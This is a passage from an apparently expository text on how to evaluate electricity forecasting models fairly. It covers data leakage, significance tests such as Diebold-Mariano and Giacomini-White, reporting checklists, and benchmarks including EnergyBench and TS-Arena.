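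A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period, even if it never saw the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast Madrid metro ridership without any metro data in its training. Its MAE was 43% lower when the training data for buses, trains and roads ran through the test period than when they stopped before it. Electricity load in neighbouring countries also moves together during a heatwave, so removing the test country from the training data may not be enough to prevent this advantage.

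The safest way to keep training data out of the test is to use only data recorded after the last training date of every model in the comparison, as Meyer and colleagues recommend and as live benchmarks do. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* leaves out PriceFM, a model built for European prices, because PriceFM's training data run to 2024 and the paper's test period starts in 2021.

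Pan and Ezzat used two datasets for the same reason. On prices from a 2014 forecasting competition, TOTO was the best of their four foundation models. On the 2025 prices it was third, with 20% more error than Chronos-2 when both had extra inputs. TOTO's developers have not disclosed all of its training data, so it may have been trained on the competition data. But the two markets also differ, and Pan and Ezzat don't claim that overlap explains the change.

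### What to hold equal

In a fair comparison, every model has the same forecast origins, test days and inputs, access to the same archive of past data, and the same chance to find a good training window on validation data. The models can then train on different numbers of days. On Nord Pool, the two-coefficient regression looked useless when every model was trained on 300 days, but the 14-coefficient regression would have been impossible to fit on six.

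Training every model on the same amount of history is the right rule when the user has little history. A company with three months of readings from a new building needs to know which model does best with three months. A test in which one model learned from four years of data would not show that.

Changing the training window cannot put a foundation model and a locally trained model on equal terms, because the foundation model has also learned from other series. A trader who wants the best forecast for tomorrow can ignore this difference, provided that the test days come after the pretraining data end. But a researcher who claims that one network design learns better than another would have to train both on the same set of series, since the winner may simply have had more data.

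## Test period length and whether a difference is real

A longer test period leaves every forecast as it was, but it gives a reader better grounds for believing the ranking.

Lago and colleagues found price studies that had tested a new model on a single day or week. Studies typically used four weeks, one from each season. With 13 weeks in each season, there are 28,561 possible sets, so a researcher could pick weeks that suit the new model, such as calm weeks for a model that handles price spikes badly. Weeks drawn at random may not represent their season either, because one winter week can be windy and sunny and the next neither. Four weeks will also usually miss rare events that can move prices a great deal, such as several power plants closing for maintenance at once.

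Lago and colleagues therefore recommend a test period of at least one year. In their own tests, they defined a year as 52 whole weeks so that every weekday appears equally often.

### When the years differ

A one-year test period includes each season only once. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four models on German prices from January 2021 to January 2024, a period that includes the European energy crisis. The three benchmarks were a LASSO regression, a neural network, and an additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. The fourth model was their own combination of ten networks. The table gives the MAEs in euros per MWh. The last column averages the three periods, weighted by their number of days.

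| Model | Before the crisis (7.5 months) | Crisis (16.5 months) | After the crisis (12 months) | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 | 22.2 |
| Neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 | 20.9 |
| Additive model | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 | 22.1 |
| Combination | **5.94** | **24.31** | **11.51** | **16.2** |

In a one-year test after the crisis, the neural network would have ranked last of the three benchmarks. Over all three years it ranks first of them, largely because about two thirds of its total error comes from the crisis months. The combination beats the best benchmark by 9% to 30% in every period, so it ranks first whichever year a researcher picks.

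*Deep Learning for Cross-Border Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) meets the one-year rule with a test on German prices in 2024. That year had the highest prices in the study's data, above even those of the 2022 crisis, so a test on 2023 would have covered quite different price conditions.

Testing on more years helps, but the worst year can dominate the average. Reporting each year separately, as Serafin and Nitka do, is more informative. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) also does this. All its models did worst in 2022, and in the final year some combined forecasts matched or slightly beat the model that was best overall.

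The one-year rule is hardest to follow for a foundation model, because the safest test days are those after its training data end. A model whose training data run to the end of June 2026 will not have a full year of test days after that date until the end of June 2027.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even in a steady market, a model can appear more accurate by luck, because the test days are only a sample. The Diebold-Mariano test (1995) estimates how likely a lead at least that large would be if the two models were equally accurate.

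Suppose that model B had a lower MAE than model A. For each test day, the researcher subtracts B's average absolute error from A's, so a positive difference means that B was closer that day. The mean of these daily differences is d̄, their standard deviation is s, and N is the number of days. The test statistic is:

DM = √N × d̄ / s

The quantity s/√N is the standard error of the mean difference, so the statistic is B's lead measured in standard errors. If the two models were equally accurate in the long run, the statistic would exceed 1.645 only 5% of the time. Researchers usually call B's lead significant at the 5% level when the statistic is above that value.

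Suppose B is better by €0.10 per MWh on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of €1. The third column of the table gives the probability of getting a statistic at least this high if the models were equally accurate. The last column gives the chance that a model whose true advantage is €0.10 passes the threshold.

| Test days | DM statistic | Probability if the models are equal | Chance of detecting a true €0.10 advantage |
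|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 29% | 14% |
| 365 | 1.91 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 730 | 2.70 | 0.3% | 85% |

A month of data would nearly always miss this advantage. A year would miss it two times in five.

### Days that resemble each other

The table assumes that each day's difference is unrelated to the previous day's. In practice, a cold spell or a run of windy days may favour one model for several days in a row, so the later days add less new information.

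Suppose the correlation between one day's difference and the next is 0.5, and that it halves with each further day. The variance of the mean difference is then larger by a factor of 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …), which is 3. The 365 days carry as much information as about 122 independent days, which is the effective sample size. The statistic falls from 1.91 to 1.10, well short of 1.645. After 730 days it is 1.56, still too low, and B would need 812 days to pass.

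Lago and colleagues' formula uses the ordinary standard deviation, which ignores this correlation. In the example, a researcher who used it would call one of two equally good models significantly better 17% of the time instead of 5%. El Mahtout and Ziel estimate the correlation up to seven days back, with less weight on more distant days. Their method would give a statistic of about 1.21 here, which removes most of the problem.

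Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated how the test behaves as correlation over time grows. Their series depended on an input that one forecast used and the other ignored. With 100 forecasts and one of their settings, the test detected a real difference 99% of the time when the input was uncorrelated over time, but only 24% of the time when its correlation from one period to the next was 0.75. When the correlation was 0.95 and the forecasts were equally accurate, the test wrongly reported a difference 31% of the time.

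This matters for comparisons with simple reference forecasts, whose errors can keep the same sign for long stretches. Coroneo and Iacone warn that it may be harder to show that a good model beats a poor reference than that it beats a close rival. Even a large gain over a naive forecast may therefore not be statistically significant.

A short test also gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a macroeconomic study, uses the common small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by:

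√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N]

Here h is the number of steps ahead. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), another macroeconomic study, then compares the result with Student's t-distribution, which raises the 5% threshold to 1.70 for 30 days. For forecasts one day ahead, the factor is 0.98 after 30 days and almost 1 after a year. For daily forecasts of the day one week ahead, it is 0.78 after 30 days and 0.98 after a year. The correction can therefore change the conclusion of a month-long test but will rarely change that of a year-long one.

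Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that, with small samples of multi-step forecasts, the estimated variance is often negative, which leaves the test statistic undefined.

### Why thousands of hours are not thousands of observations

A day-ahead model makes all 24 forecasts for a day at once from the same information, so one wrong wind forecast can cause errors in many of them. The 8,760 hourly errors in a year are therefore not independent, and setting N to 8,760 can overstate the evidence for a difference between two models. In the extreme case where the difference between the models is the same in all 24 hours of each day, using N = 8,760 instead of N = 365 would raise the example's statistic from 1.91 to 9.36 without adding any information.

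Lago and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this problem. A researcher can add up each day's absolute errors and run one test on the daily totals, which compares the models overall. Or they can run a separate test for each hour of the day to find the hours at which each model is better.

Overlapping forecasts create the same problem. Moving the forecast origin forward one hour at a time through 42 test days gives 840 week-ahead forecasts but only six separate weeks. The Chronos study of reference forecasts therefore calculated its intervals in two ways to allow for the overlap.

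### The Giacomini-White test

The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether one model was better on average. The Giacomini-White test asks whether anything known beforehand could predict which model would do better. In its simplest form, the researcher fits a regression to the daily differences d:

d(today) = a + b × d(yesterday) + error

If the two models are equally good in this stricter sense, a and b are both zero. The Diebold-Mariano test is the same regression without the b term.

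Suppose model A is better by about €1 on each day of the first half of a year, and model B is better by about €1 on each day of the second half. The average difference is about zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test detects no difference. But yesterday's difference almost always predicts today's, so the Giacomini-White test detects a clear difference. A trader could use this pattern by switching to whichever model has been better lately.

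Lago and colleagues say that price forecasters have begun to prefer the Giacomini-White test because it allows for uncertainty in a model's estimated parameters. This may be a weaker reason than it seems because, according to Coroneo and Iacone, Giacomini and White showed that the Diebold-Mariano test also remains valid for comparing forecasting methods whose parameters stay uncertain, as they do when a researcher refits a model on a moving window of fixed length.

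The results of both tests apply only to the test period. In El Mahtout and Ziel's data, the neural network's MAE was €3.35 lower than the additive model's during the crisis but €1.39 higher afterwards. A significant lead for the neural network over the three years combined would have been correct for the whole period but would have hidden that it was less accurate in the last year.

### Testing many models and choosing the window

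A 5% threshold gives about one false positive in every twenty tests where there is no real difference. Testing every pair of ten models in both directions takes 90 one-sided tests, so about four or five would look significant even if all ten models were equally accurate. The best score also owes something to luck, because if the ten scores vary independently, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard errors better than the group mean.

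The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which is strict. Another is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold-Mariano test to compare two models and a model confidence set to compare several. Building the set starts with all the models and removes the worst one at a time until a test no longer detects a difference in accuracy among those left. The final set probably contains the best model, but it may be large.

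El Mahtout and Ziel acknowledge the risk of false alarms but do not correct for it because, they say, doing so is "not common practice" in research on electricity prices.

Choosing the test window after seeing the results is a form of multiple testing that a reader can't detect. Suppose model A is truly worse than model B by €0.10, as in the earlier example, and days are independent. A still comes out ahead in about 30% of four-week windows. A year has 13 such windows, so A has a 99% chance of winning at least one. Even if the researcher requires a significant result, there is a 49% chance of finding a window in which a given one of two equally good models wins.

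### What the tests found in four studies

Lago and colleagues ran the Giacomini-White test on every pair of their ten models: four regressions, four neural networks and the average of each group. They show the results as a grid for each market, with each square coloured by the p-value for one pair. The average of the networks was significantly better than all nine other models in all five markets. No individual regression was significantly better than any individual network in any market.

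The size of a lead alone does not show whether it is significant. In France, the average of the networks had an MAE 1.8% lower than the average of the regressions, and the difference was significant. The regression with 1,092 days of history also had an MAE 1.0% lower than network 4, but that difference was not significant. The tests used only absolute errors. With squared errors, the results for France and Belgium could well have been different, since the regressions' average had the lower RMSE there.

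El Mahtout and Ziel ran Diebold-Mariano tests over 730 days, from January 2023 to January 2025. Their best model for Germany had an MAE of €11.55. Two others, both at €11.66, were not significantly worse, but the next, at €11.83, was. Two years of data were therefore not enough to distinguish models whose errors differed by about 1%, and a table that only marks the best score in bold does not show this.

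However, the paper's formula adds up each day's hourly errors with their signs before taking the absolute value, so a model that is €10 too high for 12 hours and €10 too low for the other 12 would have a daily error of zero but an MAE of €10. If the calculations followed the formula, the test compared forecasts of the daily average price, whereas the MAEs measure errors in hourly forecasts.

Suyono, Syakur and Bakhtiar (2025), in *The Limits of Forecasting*, found no significant differences between seven models that forecast the weekly load of three transformers at an Indonesian substation. They tested the models, which ranged from a straight line to exponential smoothing, on the 52 weeks of 2024. They compared them using the Friedman test, which ranks the models in each week and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They concluded that simple models are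 good enough for routine forecasts.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. A test may find no difference because it had too little data. On the second transformer, the RMSE ranged from 4.46 for the best model to 8.68 for the worst, a gap that would matter to most operators. The paper also reports how often the load fell within each model's forecast range. Some of these figures, such as 66.67% and 41.67%, are impossible with 52 weeks but would fit 12 test points.

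A study from outside electricity tested forecasts on a much larger number of errors. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, forecast monthly sales on their employer's online marketplace for technicians. Their baseline repeats last year's value for the same month, adjusted for recent growth. For the market total, the Diebold-Mariano test pooled 126 errors, and no method was significantly better than the baseline. For 1,887 individual customers, it pooled 66,068 errors, and 19 of the 24 other methods were significantly better.

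Islam and Mohammed conclude that the number of errors an evaluator pools determines the test result. Their results support this only in part, because the forecasting task changed along with the number of errors. The baseline ranked second of 19 on the smooth market total, which left little improvement for a test to detect, but 23rd of 25 on the erratic individual customers. They also averaged the differences across customers within each month, which left only 25 observations. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline, because the improvements were large enough to detect in a small sample.

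The decision-tree model LightGBM had a lower average scaled error per customer than the baseline but was significantly worse in the pooled test. Averaging scaled errors gives each customer a similar weight, whereas pooling raw errors gives large customers more weight.

### Significant, and large enough to matter

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. Such a difference can still be too small to matter in practice. A test can also fail to detect a difference that is large enough to be useful.

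On a single electricity market, tiny differences almost never reach significance. With the standard deviation of €1 used earlier, an average lead of €0.01 would need about 74 years of independent days. Tiny differences reach significance more easily in smart meter studies, where a researcher can pool errors from thousands of households. Islam and Mohammed suggest looking at the gaps between average ranks instead, because they think the number of series doesn't inflate this measure. But the gap needed for significance also shrinks as the data grow. In their study it was 0.92 with one forecast period per customer and 0.37 with about six times as many.

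A confidence interval for the difference between two models is more useful than a yes-or-no significance result. In the 365-day example, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about zero to €0.20 if the days are independent, and from −€0.08 to €0.28 if their correlation is 0.5. Both intervals include values above and below €0.05, so for a user who needs at least that gain to justify changing models, the test does not settle whether B's gain is large enough. After EnergyBench's first 32 days, its intervals also did not show which of its two leading foundation models was better.

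A slightly better model may also not be worth its extra computing time, as Lago and colleagues point out. On a laptop, the average of their regressions took 20 to 25 seconds a day to update, and the average of their networks took 8 to 20 minutes. In France, the networks' MAE was €0.07 per MWh lower. A company that traded 100 MWh every hour and lost a euro for every euro of error would save about €61,000 a year by using the networks, far more than the computing would cost. A battery owner would probably gain much less, since in the German battery study a 14% lower MAE raised profit by only 1%.

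## Reporting practices that would make results comparable

Lago and colleagues wrote a checklist to help reviewers judge new papers on price forecasting. Its 13 items deal with six problems, and the first item is a test period of at least a year.

| Problem | What a study should have |
|---|---|
| The result may be luck, or true of one place only | A year or more of test data; several markets; a significance test |
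| The competing models may be weak | Comparison with strong open-source models; up-to-date, free software for those models; daily refitting |
| The test data may have influenced the model | Settings chosen on separate validation data; a test period that comes last and overlaps with nothing |
| Nobody can repeat the study | Public data; the dates of each part of the data; a full list of inputs |
| Errors in different markets are on different scales | rMAE among the metrics |
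| The gain may not be worth the computing | Computing time beside that of existing models |

Many of these items respond to mistakes that Lago and colleagues found in published papers. Some researchers drew their test weeks at random from a year of data and trained on the rest, so the model learned from days on both sides of each test week. One paper took a rival network's settings from a study of a different market without retuning them. In *Electricity Price Forecasting: The Dawn of Machine Learning*, Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues (2022) add that researchers often refit their own model frequently but fit the benchmark only once, which makes the new model's gain look larger than it is.

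Nobody seems to have counted how many papers since 2021 follow the checklist, and individual papers follow it to differing degrees. *A Transformer approach for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2024) uses the data and software that Lago and colleagues released. Semmelmann's *On European Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* covers all 31 European price zones, tests on 15 months and reports rMAE. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* includes a significance test and releases its code and cleaned data, but the data cover only one market. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tests on eight and a half months. Some deep-learning papers published since 2023 still test on only a few days.

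### What the checklist leaves out

A study could meet all 13 items and still leave a reader unable to compare its results with another's.

The checklist doesn't include errors by lead time. That is understandable for day-ahead prices, where every model forecasts the same 24 hours, but studies of load or wind should report them because one model can be more accurate at short lead times and another at longer ones. These errors take little space to report. For example, Peters, who built a public wind forecasting website, tabulates six error measures at three-hour steps.

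A full list of inputs also doesn't show when each one became available. The price studies that used late wind and solar forecasts could have listed every input correctly without showing that those forecasts came too late. Kleinebrahm and colleagues accept that traders may have similar forecasts of their own before noon, but say that studies rarely state this assumption. They also point out that some studies leave out prices from an earlier auction on the EXAA exchange, even though these are public before the main auction closes and are known to be informative. If a paper gives no cut-off time for its inputs, a reader can't tell whether the researchers left these prices out on purpose.

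The checklist also omits the exact formula of each metric, whether each model forecasts the mean or the median, and the results for each series before averaging. Lago and colleagues print their own formulas but don't list this as a requirement for others.

Anyone who has the forecasts and the actual values can calculate errors by lead time, results for each series, and any error metric under any definition. But a file of forecasts doesn't show when the inputs became available or whether the forecasts are means or medians, so the paper has to state both.

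### A filled-in example

Suppose a study compares two models on day-ahead prices in markets X and Y. The first table describes the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Hourly day-ahead auction price, € per MWh |
| Forecast origin | 11:30 every day, for the 24 hours of the next day |
| Test period | 1 January to 31 December 2025, no days missing |
| Training history | The previous 730 days, with daily refitting |
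| Validation data | 2024, used to choose settings |
| Inputs and time of publication | Prices to the end of the current day (13:00 the day before); operator's load forecast (09:45); midnight weather run (08:00) |
| Model A | Regression trained on squared errors; issues a mean |
| Model B | Neural network trained on absolute errors; issues a median |
| Metrics | MAE and RMSE over all 8,760 hours in each market |
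| References | Price at the same hour one week earlier and one day earlier |
| Forecast file | One row per model, market and hour, with the forecast origin, the hour forecast, the forecast and the actual price |

The second table gives the errors in euros per MWh, including those of the references.

| Forecast | MAE, X | MAE, Y | RMSE, X | RMSE, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 25.00 |
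| Model B | 6.00 | 10.00 | 9.50 | 27.00 |
| Weekly reference | 10.00 | 40.00 | 16.00 | 70.00 |
| Daily reference | 12.50 | 16.00 | 20.00 | 35.00 |

The paper might report that model A wins because its rMAE against the weekly reference, averaged over the two markets, is 0.400 and model B's is 0.425. A reader who prefers the daily reference can divide by the last row instead and get 0.575 for A and 0.553 for B, so B wins. With the geometric mean, the models tie under either reference because the product of the two markets' MAEs is 60 for both models (5 × 12 for A and 6 × 10 for B). A has the lower RMSE in both markets, so it wins on that metric under either reference, but RMSE favours models that forecast the mean, as A does. The reader can see that A is better in X, that B has the lower MAE in Y, and that the reported win depended on the reference.

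The table covers only two metrics, so a reader who wants to score the models on the evening peak alone, or on the profit of a particular battery, needs the file. It would have 35,040 rows and be small enough to email.

### Publish the forecasts

Publishing forecasts would do more to make results comparable than agreeing on a metric, because readers could use the forecasts to calculate any metric, including ones developed later. Lago and colleagues published their forecasts so that others could update the results if better metrics appeared.

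With each study's forecasts and actual loads, Hopf and colleagues could have compared the 421 models using normalised RMSE, which they preferred, instead of settling for MAPE.

Significance tests are an even stronger reason to release forecasts. The Diebold-Mariano test needs the difference between two models' errors on each day, which readers can't calculate from the models' average errors, even if both papers used the same metric on the same data. Lago and colleagues therefore urge researchers to release their forecasts so that later models can be tested against them, but they didn't make this one of the 13 items.

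Releasing forecasts doesn't let readers check everything. If a model produces only medians, a reader can calculate their RMSE but can't find out how well the model would have forecast the mean. Publishing several quantiles for each hour would help. Readers also can't confirm from the released file that the researchers made the forecasts without looking at the outcomes.

Private data are the main obstacle. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) point out in *FETS Benchmark* that energy systems are critical infrastructure, so their data are often sensitive. A study that uses both public and private data can still share part of its work. *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) makes its predictions for the public solar data available, but not the private data or the predictions made from them, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the private-data results.

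Often, though, only the inputs or the code are private. The files behind *Cap-Aware Boosting* include employer-owned code and exchange data that the researchers had not cleared for release, but the stored forecasts are enough to rebuild the paper's tables. Where the actual values are public, as with auction prices and national load, a company can publish its forecasts without revealing how it made them. Where the actual values are private, it could publish the errors divided by a constant. Readers could then calculate relative MAE and RMSE, though not MAPE. Publishing errors suits large groups of customers better than single households, because even errors could reveal something about a household, such as when the occupants were away.

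Companies may still refuse to release their forecasts, because forecasts have commercial value before the market closes and a record of bad ones is embarrassing. The commercial concern no longer applies once the day has passed. Academic rules are also fairly lenient. *NSW-EPNews* reproduces the guidelines of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which encourage the release of code and data but don't allow reviewers to reject a paper just for leaving out code unless the code is central to its contribution.

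### Shared tests on past data

Researchers can avoid many reporting problems by running their models on a test that others already use. Five are now available for electricity.

| Test | Coverage | Test data | Who runs the models | Inputs besides past values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-market benchmark | Hourly prices in five markets | Two years, ending between 2016 and 2018 | Each researcher | Two day-ahead forecasts per market |
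| FETS | 54 tasks in nine categories | Past data, from 2022 onwards where possible | Obermeier and colleagues | Weather and calendar |
| TS-Arena | 186 price, load and generation series from Germany, the US and Finland | Recorded after the forecast | The platform and outside participants | None |
| Energy-Arena | Wind, solar and load in two zones, prices in 15 | Recorded after the forecast | Participants | Anything available before the deadline |
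| EnergyBench | Price, load, wind and solar in six zones | Recorded after the forecast | The benchmark, from submitted code | A fixed public set, including weather |

The five-market benchmark by Lago and colleagues has six years of data for each market, with the last two reserved for testing. It includes the two benchmark models and their forecasts, so researchers can compare a new model with them without retraining them. Its weakness is that the data end in 2018, before the energy crisis and the move to quarter-hourly prices. Kleinebrahm and colleagues doubt that the best method on such data would still be competitive.

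FETS is broader and newer, with tasks ranging from national load to district heating and electric vehicle charging. Obermeier and colleagues compared foundation models with two tree-based methods, XGBoost and random forest, that they trained and tuned on each task. The foundation models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had median NRMSEs of 0.472 and 0.474 across the tasks, against 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forest. The 23% gap between Chronos-2 and XGBoost is large, but the gap between the two foundation models is too small to mean much. A grid operator also can't tell from a median over 54 tasks which model is best for load, so the results by category are more useful.

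When researchers reuse a fixed test set and keep whichever variant scores best, they gradually fit their choices to the test data, even if no single paper does anything wrong. Foundation models may also have trained on that data.

In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models on newly arriving data from 11 domains, including weather, traffic and finance, and reported that the rankings differed dramatically from those on fixed benchmarks. This is consistent with models overfitting the fixed benchmarks but doesn't prove it, because testing on different series would change the rankings anyway. The data also include no electricity load or prices.

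### Forecasts made before the outcome

Live benchmarks collect forecasts first and score them when the actual values arrive, so no model can have trained on the answers.

TS-Arena runs 14 daily contests. In each one, participants receive the latest values of a group of series, but no weather forecasts, and must submit their predictions before the next value appears, which may be only 15 minutes later. These deadlines don't follow those of any market. A public archive of the forecasts, actual values and inputs begins with the first quarter of 2026.

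The standings in *TS-Arena* (2025) come from a simulation of 2025 rather than live forecasts, although each foundation model entered only from its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest rating (1,289) and TiRex the second highest (1,270), but TiRex had the lower average error, with a MASE of 0.682 against 0.732 for Chronos-2. The paper attributes this to larger models winning more often but missing by more when they lose. Another possibility is that the averages cover different days, since Chronos-2 took part only from mid-October and TiRex from the end of May.

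The intervals around these ratings are also hard to interpret. The platform updates its ratings after each round, so they depend on the order of the rounds. It calculates the intervals by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, which measures the effect of the order but not the uncertainty from which days the rounds happened to cover. In the 2025 results, a model with 1,150 rounds and a model with 5,090 both have intervals about 180 points wide, although the second has over four times as much data.

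Energy-Arena participants submit forecasts for the whole next day before noon, in line with market deadlines. They can use any data they like, and the platform scores them over the last 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. They can describe their inputs, but nobody checks the descriptions. They can also keep their forecasts private and show only their scores, which makes the platform attractive to companies. Energy-Arena is better suited to comparing forecasters than models, because a participant may win by buying better weather data. Kleinebrahm and colleagues describe the platform but report no standings.

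### How EnergyBench works

EnergyBench began on 2 October 2026, and by the end of the month it had 43 active entries. Genov and colleagues run every model themselves from submitted code, so all the models have the same public data and deadline.

At 11:30 each day the system saves a copy of the inputs, including the last 28 days of each series, three weather forecasts, the operators' load forecasts and the costs of gas and carbon. The models then run and must finish their forecasts before the auction closes at noon. The system marks any later forecast as late and never scores it. On 4 November the whole run took 17 minutes on a small server.

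The system scores prices that afternoon and the other series after the day is over. Operators sometimes revise their measurements, so the system rechecks them until the third day after delivery and rescores any day whose total changes by more than 0.5%. It keeps and publishes the forecasts, inputs and revisions, so anyone can recalculate a score.

EnergyBench reports two kinds of result. The first is the relative error, a model's summed errors divided by those of the weekly reference. The second is a rating based on pairwise wins. For each series on each day, every pair of models plays a game, and the one with the smaller error wins. Each model has a strength p, estimated from all the games together, so that:

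Probability that model i beats model j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Rating of model i = 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀ pᵢ

The average rating is 1,000, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their games. Because the calculation uses all the games at once, their order doesn't matter.

To get the interval, Genov and colleagues draw days at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratings. They do this 200 times and keep the middle 95% of the results. They draw whole days because all the games on one day share the same weather.

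The table shows some of the entries after 32 days. All of them except the weekly reference use weather data.

| Entry | Rating | 95% interval | Games' series-days | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five foundation models and LightGBM | 1,259 | 1,222 to 1,303 | 306 | 0.240 |
| Median of five foundation models | 1,223 | 1,189 to 1,264 | 306 | 0.247 |
| t0-gamma | 1,207 | 1,171 to 1,247 | 390 | 0.275 |
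| Timestral | 1,193 | 1,165 to 1,225 | 390 | 0.273 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 1,192 | 1,167 to 1,219 | 525 | 0.282 |
| Chronos-2 | 1,186 | 1,163 to 1,221 | 525 | 0.295 |
| LightGBM, two years of training | 1,139 | 1,100 to 1,169 | 390 | 0.293 |
| Weekly reference | 756 | 724 to 792 | 532 | 1.000 |

The four leading single models are within 21 points of each other, and their intervals overlap almost completely. A gap of 21 points means t0-gamma should beat Chronos-2 in about 53% of games, so a reader can't say which of the four is best.

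The relative errors need to be compared with care because the entries joined on different dates. The two combined forecasts started on 20 October, and in the table the better one appears 12% more accurate than Timestral, the best single model. Over the 14 days on which the combined forecasts ran, the best single model was TimesFM 3.0, and the better combined forecast's relative error was only 4% lower (0.240 against 0.251). Genov and colleagues consider 14 days too few to rank the combined forecasts reliably against the best models they combine.

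Ratings avoid this problem because they compare models only on shared days, but they ignore the size of each win. On wind and solar, LightGBM won only 44% of games against the forecasts that grid operators publish before the auction, yet its overall error was about the same. Someone who pays for every megawatt of error should therefore compare relative errors over shared days.

### Objections to shared tests

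A compulsory metric could favour some users over others, such as traders over grid operators. Letting visitors sort by any metric, as Energy-Arena does, avoids this but also lets participants advertise whichever metric ranks them highest. It would be better to name one main metric in advance and publish the forecasts, so that users with other needs can rank the models themselves. Energy-Arena also accepts forecasts as whole distributions, so a scorer could take the summary that suits each metric.

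Live records avoid the leaks that can affect fixed datasets, but they are short. The first 32 days of EnergyBench contain neither a winter peak in demand nor a summer peak in solar output, and the zones are all in north-western Europe. The intervals show how much the ratings might vary over similar days, but don't account for other seasons or regions. Genov and colleagues also chose which comparisons to make after seeing the data, though anyone can repeat them on other days. Until live records cover a full year, researchers have good reason to use past data to cover a wide range of places and seasons, and live data to check for leaks and overfitting.

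Participants who submit their own forecasts can lower their average error by skipping difficult days. Suppose a team's model has an MAE of 5 on 25 days and 20 on the other five. Its average is 7.5, but that falls to 5 if the team skips the five worst days. Farrokhabadi reports that a 2021 forecasting competition removed teams with more than five missing submissions from its leaderboard, so a team could still have done this. Genov and colleagues describe a stricter rule on Predico, a platform for renewable forecasts. Predico gives an absent participant the 75th percentile of that day's scores, which is worse than most other participants' scores.

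EnergyBench leaves the games that a model misses out of its rating. Genov and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they run the models themselves, so no entrant can choose which games to miss. A model could still crash more often on unusual days, for example when a weather input is incomplete, and these failures would not lower its rating. The website lists every failed run, so a user who needs a forecast every day can check how often each model failed.
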